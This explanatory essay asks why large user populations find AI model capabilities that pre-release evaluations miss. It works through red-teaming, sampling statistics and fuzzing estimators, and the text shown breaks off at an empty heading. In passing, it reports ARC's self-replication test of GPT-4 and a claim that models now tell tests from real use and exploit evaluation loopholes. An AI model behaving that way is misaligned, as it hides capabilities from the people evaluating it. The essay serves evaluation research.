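# Why millions of users find AI capabilities that pre-release evaluators miss

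## The claim, and the two searches it compares

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and that can then answer questions, write programs or hold a conversation. Its developers choose the data and the training method but do not program each ability, so they have to find out after training what the model can do. Developers and outside evaluators find some abilities through pre-release evaluations, the tests they run before the public can use the model. Users discover more after release, mostly by accident.

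Since at least 2022, people inside AI companies have claimed that users find capabilities that evaluators miss before release. If they are right, a clean evaluation gives less assurance than it seems to, and the public does some of the testing without knowing it. The argument should let readers judge how much a given evaluation has missed and how hard to test before release. It also bears on how to stage a release and whether to accept an equivalence claim, meaning a claim that a new model version differs from an earlier one by no more than a stated margin and so needs less fresh testing.

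A capability is something a model can do under some input, tools and setting, even if no one has yet seen it do so. A behaviour is something the model does in a given run. A model may have a capability but rarely show it, so finding it can take a search.

### What evaluators do before release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes one such search. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. More than 50 experts, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and healthcare, red-teamed the model, meaning they attacked it to find its flaws. OpenAI worked for six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch. It also built automated tests for content its policies forbid, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, and ran them on successive versions of the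 model. The prompt sets were modest in size. One comparison with earlier models used 5,214 user prompts, with one response from each model, and a public collection that OpenAI used to measure toxic text holds 100,000 sentence snippets.

Access varied, and some experts worked with an early version of GPT-4 that had few safeguards. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire resources. ARC placed the model in a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. This scaffold was a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The model was ineffective at the task, but ARC could not train it further for the purpose and never had access to the version that the public received, which could handle longer inputs and was better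 at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement about the launched model would require both further training and access to that version.

The evaluation suite is the fixed, finite set of tests in such an exercise. It can cover only listed capabilities, which are those that evaluators have named in advance and built a test for. Self-replication was on OpenAI's list in 2023. An unlisted capability is one that nobody has named in advance, so the suite has no test for it. Evaluators also search for unlisted capabilities outside the suite. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a later round in which 65 red teamers used the model through a phone app. Their instructions included "exploratory capability discovery", but 65 people can explore only so much.

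### What users do after release

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each sent one prompt a week, that would be 7,000 times as many prompts each week as the 100,000 snippets above, though spread over several companies' models. Very few of these people are looking for capabilities. They want a letter written or a spreadsheet fixed, and they bring their own documents, languages, software and patience. A minority do probe the models on purpose. "It's human nature to try to break these things," the computer scientist Mark Riedl told The Washington Post in 2023, when a new Microsoft chatbot was misbehaving in public.

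Users also have disadvantages in their search. They normally get the version of the model with safeguards, and most cannot train it further. A user who sees something new may not realize it is new, and has no duty to report it.

A try is one use of the model that could have shown a given capability, and the hit rate is the chance that one try shows it. Evaluators have few tries, but they can raise the hit rate through elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what better elicitation would draw out. Users have an enormous number of tries, at whatever hit rate ordinary use gives.

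Two other probabilities are easy to confuse with the hit rate. The discovery probability is the chance that the next try shows a kind of behaviour not seen so far, whatever that behaviour is. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed query, sampled once, produces a given behaviour. It is a probability because a model's replies to the same query vary from run to run.

Developers can also get some of the benefit of users' search before full release. In a deployment simulation, they replay real past conversations using an unreleased model and examine its replies. In a staged release, they give the model to larger and larger groups, deciding at each stage whether to expand further.

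### Where the claim comes from

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest early statement of the claim. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly and very predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Particular abilities improve less smoothly. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while a model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

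Open-ended inputs help explain why users find capabilities that evaluators miss. A model accepts any text, so a capability can stay unknown until somebody happens to supply an input that calls for it. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that creators and users may be unaware of most of what a trained model can do. Abrupt jumps in capability are less relevant to users. They make it hard to forecast a large model's abilities from those of smaller models, but once the large model exists, anyone who thinks to give it an addition problem can see that it can add.

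To illustrate, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's own language models to predict from a short description whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, a task that such models did not normally perform. The largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk score whose accuracy and racial bias others had already criticised. When the description included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Neither the model nor COMPAS is a reliable predictor, and the researchers think that nobody should use language models for this purpose. Still, the ability was available to anyone who asked for it, although in this case the developer's own researchers did the asking.

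The best-known version of the claim came a year later. At a conference on 14 February 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and a former vice president of research at OpenAI, said that developers "have to deploy it to a million people" before they discover some of the things a model can do. He worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it. *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023) reported his remarks in The Washington Post three days after he spoke. The article also ran under the title *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

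Amodei's own examples are less one-sided than the claim. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, its staff found that the model could speak Italian and write Python, neither of which they had anticipated. After release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. So staff made two of the three discoveries, and the third was similar to their discovery that the model could write Python. The million looks like a figure of speech, and Amodei offered no calculation for it.

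In March 2023 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, applied the idea to GPT-4, which had just come out. Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of the model's "capability surface", and that the cleverest uses would appear over months and years through "collective discovery". He concluded that nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either.

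These three statements come from connected sources. Amodei and Clark both co-wrote the 2022 paper, and both had worked at OpenAI. De Vynck and colleagues also point out, alongside Amodei's remark, that companies have a financial reason to release early, since release is how they find new uses for their models. None of this makes the claim false, but the agreement among the three statements adds little to the evidence for it.

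OpenAI made a more limited concession from the evaluators' side. In its GPT-4 document, it called the expert red teaming "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks" and admitted that its choice of experts probably favoured risks already familiar to academics and AI companies. Such caution is reasonable because a test that elicits a capability shows that the model has it, but when a test elicits nothing, the capability may be absent or the test may have missed it. How far a run of failures narrows down these possibilities can be calculated.

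By 2026 the concern had spread from a few developers to an assessment by more than 100 experts, and it had a second cause. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This problem is separate from having too few tries. If a model behaves differently under test than in use, the hit rate differs between the two searches, and adding more tests of the same kind will not fix that.

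### Three premises and two conclusions

Leaving that second cause aside, the argument for the users' search rests on three premises: there are very many users, their tasks are far more diverse than those a few dozen experts would think of, and no one has a complete list of what a model can do.

Users' reach depends on all three premises holding together, so the argument weakens wherever one is missing, for instance when a model is released only to programmers at a few firms. A million people who ask for the same pasta recipe have together tried little more than one thing. Hundreds of millions of people with very different sums to do will never discover a new function in a pocket calculator, because its functions are all on the keys.

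The weaker of two possible conclusions is that no finite test suite is complete. This follows almost from open-endedness alone and is hard to dispute. Practical limits also constrain testing well before logical ones do. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, observed in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) that a company which tried to anticipate every type of interaction might take so long that competitors would undercut it. But the weak conclusion gives no reason to favour users over evaluators, since users' conversations are finite too. Incomplete tests can also still justify action. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons.

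The strong conclusion is that users will find important capabilities before evaluators do. The weak conclusion does not entail it. Suppose a suite misses ten thousand capabilities, all as minor as writing limericks in a rare dialect, but catches every one that could do serious harm. The suite is incomplete, yet the strong conclusion is false. The strong conclusion also requires that the suite missed something important, that ordinary use elicits it often enough to matter, and that somebody notices and reports it.

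Those facts may well not hold for the most dangerous capabilities. During the GPT-4 evaluation, one red teamer connected the model to a literature search, a molecule search, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking what suppliers sell, which it used to find purchasable alternatives to a given chemical. The demonstration used a harmless starting point, a leukaemia drug, but OpenAI warned that the method could carry over to dangerous compounds. Few members of the public would connect such a set of tools by accident, but an evaluator who knew what to worry about did so before release. Whether the strong conclusion holds therefore depends on the kind of capability, and can be settled only by checking who found what first.

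### Three things that users find

Reports of user discoveries tend to run together finds that have different causes and different remedies.

Some missed capabilities are unlisted, such as GPT-3's ability to write websites in JavaScript, at least by Amodei's account. More runs of the existing tests would not have found it, because none of them covered it, but a more varied group of testers might have. The line between listed and unlisted is a little unclear, since an evaluator who had listed "writing computer code" could say that the list already included JavaScript and that the tests were too narrow.

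That would make it a different kind of find, a listed capability that the tests drew out too weakly. A clearer case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Following the researcher Samuel Bowman, Matuschak (2023) notes in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* that people discovered this technique well after GPT-3 was developed. Arithmetic was already a standard test by then, but a good way of asking had been missing. Better elicitation fixes that, no matter who does it.

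The remaining finds are rare behaviours that the right kind of test could have shown but happened not to. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, then open to invited users, told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him and kept returning to the subject. Microsoft responded with an update aimed at long conversations, and said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. A tester who stuck to short exchanges would probably not have seen this behaviour. But a handful of journalists, researchers and analysts brought it to light within about a week, when Microsoft said only thousands of people had used the new Bing. The behaviour may have been rare only because long conversations were, in which case a few testers told to keep talking could have found it before launch.

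## Counting tries, and what a clean test result rules out

Users make far more tries than evaluators do. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

The most widely reported figures are for OpenAI's ChatGPT. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which OpenAI published on 29 September, gives 1.2 billion weekly users. The company still gave "more than 1.2 billion" at a December press briefing, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

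The latest official prompt count dates from July 2025, when OpenAI told the news site Axios that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. Journalists were still using that figure in mid-2026, for instance in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. That works out at about 25 messages per user per week. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. This projection may be too high if the newest users are light users, but it may also be too low, because people send 50% more messages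 a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

OpenAI used 5,214 prompts to compare GPT-4 with its earlier models. At the 2025 rate, ChatGPT received that many prompts in about a fifth of a second.

Most of those prompts are irrelevant to any particular capability. A request for a birthday message, for example, is not a try at finding flaws in a program. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which coding help makes up 4.6% of requests. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that is about 115 million coding requests, though the share and the count come from different years. OpenAI puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages, or roughly 195 million a day on the same basis. Both counts are still huge compared with any test suite.

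### The rule of three

Suppose that evaluators test for a behaviour N times and never see it. If each try has the same hit rate, p, and the tries are independent, then the chance that one try is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all N are clean is (1 − p)^N. To find out what a clean run rules out, look for the hit rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so Np ≈ 3 and

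p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the hit rate after N independent tries with no hits is about 3/N. The approximation is good even for small tests. At N = 100, the exact bound is 2.95%, compared with 3% from the rule. Evaluators who want 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6.

The table below applies the rule to a capability that a billion uses a day could show.

| Clean tries | Upper bound on the hit rate | Occurrences a day at that bound |
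|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

So 10,000 clean tries, a large test by current standards, can't rule out up to 300,000 occurrences a day. To lower that limit to one a day, evaluators would need 3 billion clean tries, more than the daily traffic OpenAI reported for all of ChatGPT in 2025. They can't realistically reach that number by running more tests of the same kind.

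The 300,000 is a ceiling rather than a forecast, and the true number may be zero. The 95% is also easy to misread. It means that if the hit rate were above 3 in 10,000, evaluators would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the hit rate has a 95% chance of being lower, because that also depends on how plausible a high rate was before anyone ran the test. (Someone who started out thinking every hit rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would end up with nearly the same bound, but that is an odd starting point for most behaviours.)

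The same arithmetic applies to users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives a harmful output once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. On average, it produces one harmful output a day. A footnote equates this average with the chance of at least one such output, but that chance is about 63% on a given day and above 99.9% over a week. A test of 1,000 queries would produce a harmful output about 0.1% of the time.

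### Tries, hit rates and reports

The expected number of reports from each side is n × p × r, where n is the number of tries, p is the hit rate per try, and r is the chance that someone recognises a hit and reports it. A fair comparison needs all three, so the numbers above don't establish that users always find more. If the tries are independent, 3 expected reports give a 95% chance of at least one, which is the rule of three in reverse.

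In the first of two made-up cases, evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a small office network. The capability is on their list, so they can work on eliciting it. Suppose this work makes the model succeed in 1 of 20 tries. Among ordinary users, perhaps one use in a billion has the right set-up and succeeds.

In the second case, the model can read an obsolete form of shorthand from photographs of old letters. Nobody on the evaluation team has thought of this, and their tests rarely involve it. But some users are family historians who have old letters written in this shorthand.

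| Case (all values assumed) | n | p | r | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network break-in, evaluators | 2,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Network break-in, users, per day | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shorthand, evaluators | 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 | 0.000005 |
| Shorthand, users, per day | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 |

Evaluators find the break-in capability many times over before release, while users would take about 100 days on average to produce a single report. With the shorthand, users produce a report a day and evaluators almost certainly find nothing, even though they ran five times as many tests as for the break-in capability. Users' n and r are the same in both cases, but p differs and decides the outcome. Evaluators can raise p only for something they have thought of.

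The reporting rate matters just as much, because a hundredfold fall in r cancels out a hundredfold rise in n. If one in 10,000 of the family historians' successes led to a report, instead of one in 100, the first report would take 100 days on average instead of one. The values of r in the table are guesses, and r probably varies widely between capabilities. People like to show off a surprising trick, but a criminal who has broken into a network has good reason to keep quiet. In the break-in case, users succeed once a day, and 99 out of 100 successes go unreported. For harm, the relevant number is n × p, whether or not anyone tells the developer.

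Evaluators also fail to recognise some hits, particularly when software checks the replies. In one of their measures, Jones and colleagues counted a reply about making chlorine gas as useful if it contained the word "bleach". This check is quick and suits its purpose, but it would miss anything else of interest in the reply. If checks catch only a fraction r of hits, the upper bound after a clean run becomes 3/(rN), so a check that misses half of them doubles the bound. For a behaviour that nobody checks for, r is zero and a clean result gives no bound. Estimating how many such behaviours remain unseen requires a different method, based on the pattern of those already found.

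For a listed behaviour, evaluators can raise the hit rate and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harmful replies. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful replies would only have shown that the rate was probably below 6 in 1,000. The method still needs a judge that recognises the behaviour, so it doesn't help with the shorthand.

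### When users repeat one another

All of this treats each user's try as a fresh one, but many users repeat one another, like the million people asking for the same pasta recipe. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. They deal with it by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent tries that would give as much information:

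n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the total number of tries, m is the number of tries in each group of similar users, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two tries in the same group. This correlation is 0 if the result of one try gives no information about the other, and 1 if every try in a group has the same result. The formula assumes that groups are equal in size and independent of one another.

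The formula for n_eff comes from the variance of the observed hit rate, which is how much that rate would vary if the search were repeated many times. If a single try has variance v, the average of n independent tries has variance v/n. If each try instead has correlation ρ with m − 1 others, the variance grows to v(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to v/n_eff gives the formula.

If a million tries come in groups of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The million tries are then equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones, roughly as many as a large evaluation suite contains.

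To see why the loss is so great, imagine that a capability shows up in a tenth of tries in a few groups and never in the others, which produces a correlation of about 0.1. Fifty tries are almost always enough to show which kind of group this is, and the remaining 950 add next to nothing. If the overall hit rate is p, a fraction 10p of the groups must be ones where the capability shows up. Searching a whole group is therefore about as likely to reveal it as ten independent tries. (When hits are spread among groups in some other way, the formula gives only a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one.)

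Adding more people to the same groups therefore helps very little. Ten million tries in 1,000 groups are worth about 9,990 independent ones, barely more than before, while ten million in 10,000 groups are worth about 99,000. At the scale of ChatGPT, a billion uses in groups of a million would be worth 10,000 independent tries, which is no advantage in numbers over a good test suite. In groups of 1,000, they would be worth 9.9 million. The case for users' search therefore depends much more on the variety of things users do than on the number of users.

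The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, and that after six months people have tried twice as many distinct tasks as when they started. But according to Rijo, practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests and writing 21%, together almost half of all use. These categories are far too broad to give a value for ρ, since a will and a wedding speech both count as writing. The right groups also depend on the capability. Two lawyers in different countries may duplicate each other's search when they ask for a contract, but not when they ask for a translation.

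When users repeat each other's tries, they discover less, but the number of hits stays the same. A behaviour that occurs 300,000 times a day still occurs that often when the users are all alike.

### Where the assumptions fail

Evaluators' tests, like users' tries, are not independent. Suppose a suite of 10,000 tests consists of 100 templates with 100 variants each, and the correlation within a template is again 0.1. The suite is then equivalent to about 920 independent tests, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 33 in 10,000.

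The hit rate also varies. Angell and colleagues tested five small, openly available models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave each model 313 such requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). When they took one reply to each request, choosing the most probable word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3%, which is one request, to 17.9%. Innocent rewording of a query could also change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The exact percentages may not carry over to larger models with more safeguards, but a single harmless reply to one wording is weak evidence that a model won't give a harmful reply on another try.

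If evaluators draw their tests at random from real use, the rule of three still gives a valid bound of 3/N on the average hit rate, even when queries differ. But a low average can include a few queries that often succeed. If one query in 10,000 succeeds half the time and all the others never do, the average hit rate is 1 in 20,000, and a random test of 10,000 queries has a 61% chance of finding no hits. With a billion uses a day, there would be 50,000 hits, all among the 100,000 queries of that one type. The people who send those queries would find the behaviour ordinary. Jones and colleagues focus on such high-probability queries when they forecast how often a specified behaviour will appear after release.

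Hit rates also change over time as people find new uses for a model. Writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests in just over two years, so a test set that matched real use in July 2024 would be badly out of date by late 2026. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test, a trial with a limited group of real users, can partly correct for differences between tests and real use, but not for later changes.

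Tests that do not resemble ordinary use can overstate or understate how often a behaviour occurs there. Let k be the hit rate in tests divided by the hit rate in use. Since a clean run limits the rate in tests to 3/N, it limits the rate in use to 3/(kN). If skilled elicitation makes a hit 100 times as likely as in ordinary use, 10,000 clean tests limit the rate in use to 3 in a million, rather than 3 in 10,000. But if the tests mostly leave out the conditions that bring on the behaviour, as short test conversations would have done with Bing, k might be one hundredth, and the limit would be 3 in 100. k is also lower if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Evaluators cannot estimate k from a clean result alone. They need behaviours that have turned up both in tests and in use, so that they can compare the two rates.

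## Estimating what no test has yet shown

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the hit rate of a behaviour that testers have named and can recognise. For behaviours nobody has thought of, testers have to estimate from the pattern of behaviours already found. Ecologists have done this for decades, because they can never catch every animal. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of tropical rainforest. They found 6,144 species and had to estimate how many they had missed.

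The computer scientist Marcel Böhme saw that software testers face the same task. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which is automated testing with generated inputs, usually to find security flaws. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and what the program does with that input corresponds to the animal's species. In his experiments, a species was a path, the route an input takes through the program's code.

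### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a search has made n tries, and f1 kinds of behaviour have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next try shows a kind not seen so far, is

U ≈ f1/n

To see why, pick any of the n tries and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown a new kind of behaviour only if no other try had shown that kind. This is true of f1 of the n tries, the ones whose kind of behaviour appeared exactly once. So the next try should have about an f1/n chance of showing something new.

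The algebra agrees. Let p_i be the chance that a try shows kind i, and suppose that tries are independent and each shows one kind. After n tries, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and the next try then shows it with probability p_i. The expected discovery probability is therefore the sum, over all kinds, of

p_i (1 − p_i)^n

Kind i turns up exactly once with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), since any of the n tries could be the one that shows it. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f1. Dividing by n leaves the sum of

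p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average, f1/n equals the discovery probability one try earlier, so it slightly overestimates the current probability, but the difference hardly matters when n is large. Testers can calculate f1/n without knowing any of the p_i or how many kinds there are.

If 50 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tries, the estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, so about one in every 200 further tries should show something new, at least at first.

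Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate during the Second World War, while working on German naval Enigma messages. Operators chose a three-letter group from a book as part of the key, and they chose some far more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group the codebreakers had already seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version of this problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message will use a new group. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

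The estimate also puts an upper limit on risk. If no input has crashed a program so far, any crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one can't exceed the discovery probability. This holds only if the tester's software would recognise the crash.

But a discovery probability does not determine how many kinds remain. A figure of 0.5% could come from 50 unseen kinds that each occur once in 10,000 tries, or from 5,000 that each occur once in a million. Böhme estimates the total number of kinds with Chao1, a method from ecology. It adds f1²/(2 × f2) to the number already seen, where f1 and f2 are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. If f1 is 50, Chao1 adds 50 kinds when f2 is 25 and 250 when f2 is 5. The result is a lower bound, because there may be many kinds so rare that almost none of them appear in the sample. Neither estimate measures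 how serious the unseen kinds are.

### How the estimates performed on software

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, ten times on each of six open-source programs, for 100 hours per run. The table gives averages over the ten runs. The estimated total at six hours is the number of paths found by then divided by their estimated share of all paths.

| Program | Paths after 6 hours | Estimated share of all paths | Implied total | Paths after 100 hours |
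|---|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 98.7% | 2,646 | 2,665 |
| wireshark | 427 | 98.0% | 436 | 456 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 95.2% | 2,336 | 2,623 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 86.3% | 1,206 | 1,444 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 71.8% | 3,370 | 2,568 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 57.3% | 8,850 | 7,656 |

For four of the six programs, the fuzzer had found more paths after 100 hours than the early estimate of the total. Libxml2 also passed its estimate later, when Böhme left the fuzzer running for 800 hours and it found about 10,850 paths. Only the estimate for ffmpeg was too high. An estimate designed as a lower bound will often be too low, which makes a search look closer to complete than it is.

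A search can seem finished when it isn't. One run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, levelled off at around 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Such jumps can happen when an input finally has the right value in the right place, such as the fixed code that begins some file formats, and reaches a whole region of the program that earlier inputs had not.

Böhme checked the estimates of discovery probability mainly by comparing ten runs on the same program. The estimates agreed to within a factor of ten, but they could agree and still all be wrong.

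Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, checked the estimates against later results. They fuzzed eight programs 20 times each and, at successive points in the first 24 hours, counted how many of an equal number of further inputs reached new code. They also addressed the problem that a single input runs many pieces of code, so if each piece counts as a kind, one input can add hundreds of kinds at once. In their made-up example, after 99 inputs, four pieces of code have been seen exactly once, so f1/n is about 0.04. The 100th input takes a long branch that no earlier input had entered, and f1 rises to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

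To fix this, they count inputs instead of pieces of code, including only inputs that ran at least one piece of code no other input has run. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate is 0.03. After 24 hours of a real run on a font library, 425 pieces of code had each been run by exactly one input, and 59 inputs accounted for all of them. In the next batch of the same size, 58 inputs reached new code. Across the eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the original estimate's, although it hardly helped for one image library.

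The same correction makes sense for an AI model, since one surprising reply can reveal several new things. But it doesn't account for tries that copy one another, because Lee and Böhme still assume in their main analysis that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If 10,000 tries were 5,000 pairs of exact copies with identical results, nothing could turn up exactly once, and the estimate would be zero however much remained unseen. A test suite built from a few templates comes close to this, and so do users who pass a trick around.

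### The cost of the next find

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more a larger search finds. They used more than four years of processor time to run two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated doubling the number of machines by halving every recorded time, which assumes that the machines share each useful input instantly and without overhead.

On this basis, finding the same bugs faster requires linearly more machines. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, one machine took an average of 5 hours and 40 minutes to find what 512 machines would find in under a minute, though this follows almost automatically from dividing the times by 512. The result for new bugs is more informative. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new finds, so finding linearly more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines.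 A straight line relating extra vulnerabilities to the number of doublings explained over 97% of the variation. In three of the six programs tested with AFL, the number of new inputs worth keeping grew even more slowly.

The likely reason is how bugs are distributed by rarity. A program might have ten bugs that each occur once in 1,000 tries, ten that occur once in 2,000, ten that occur once in 4,000, and so on. A search of n tries finds most of the bugs that occur more often than once in n and few of the rarer ones, so doubling n finds about ten more. Böhme and Falk found the same pattern when they simulated this kind of distribution. They point out that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one is left.

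If each group contains a single bug, each new find takes twice as much search as the last. A million times more search then yields only about 20 more finds, because 20 doublings multiply the search by 1,048,576.

This weakens the argument from the number of users. A billion uses a day is 100,000 times as many tries as a suite of 10,000 tests, but only about 17 doublings. The same law limits evaluators, who have to pay for their tries. A suite ten times as large costs about ten times as much and adds just over three doublings, whereas the users' 17 are a by-product of ordinary use.

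The number of new kinds found by doubling a search depends on how many kinds there are at each level of rarity, and f1, the number of kinds seen exactly once, gives a hint of this. If each level of rarity has about the same number of kinds, f1 stays roughly constant as the search grows. The chance of finding a new kind on try x is then about f1/x, and adding up these chances from n to 2n gives f1 × ln 2. In the example with 50 kinds seen once in 10,000 tries, each doubling should find about 35 new kinds, and a search of a billion tries should find about 580 more than the tests did.

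That projection could be badly wrong. If the 50 are the last members of a limited set, users will soon stop finding new ones, and the test results can't show whether they are. Ecologists usually extrapolate to no more than twice the size of their sample. Böhme cites a 2016 proof that a sample of n can support estimates for a search at most about ln(n) times as large. For 10,000 tests, that limit is roughly 92,000 tries, and in 2025 ChatGPT received that many prompts in about three seconds.

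Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk thought improving the fuzzer was a better investment than adding machines. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. It does this by changing the hit rates, which cannot be done by running more of the same search.

### What fresh searchers add

Hit rates can also depend on who is searching, so an estimate from one search applies only to that way of searching. If evaluators write nearly all their prompts in English, a falling discovery probability means that they are running out of new finds in English. The first Tamil speaker to use the model may still find something new within minutes.

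Bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outside security researchers for the flaws they report, offer some evidence on this. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed the rewards from 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's k-th find fell as k^−1.85. On that curve, for every 100 researchers who make a first find, about 28 make a second and only one or two make a tenth. But researchers who had stopped finding bugs in one programme were still finding them in others. When Maillart and colleagues counted each researcher's finds across all programmes, the frequency fell as k^−1.05, so about 48 of every 100 would make a second find and nine would make a tenth.

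New researchers seemed to keep a programme productive. The number of bugs found rose in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues think that each researcher has a particular mix of skills and habits of mind, suited to finding only a limited number of the bugs in any one piece of software.

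This evidence is weaker than the exponent suggests. It compares different programmes of different sizes, and a large, famous company probably attracts more researchers and also has more software with bugs in it. The data consist of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing do not seem to appear in them. If so, the number of bugs could never be smaller than the number of researchers, which alone pushes the exponent towards 1. Some of the fall in individual yield must also come from researchers choosing to leave older programmes when new ones opened with bugs that were easier to find.

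Even so, more tries by the same fuzzer brought fewer and fewer new finds, while larger crowds of bounty hunters showed no sign of such a decline. The contrast is suggestive, although neither study compares the two kinds of growth directly. Ordinary users are only loosely comparable to bounty hunters, who are skilled, paid and looking for flaws, so for most users the variety has to come from their tasks.

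### From programs to AI models

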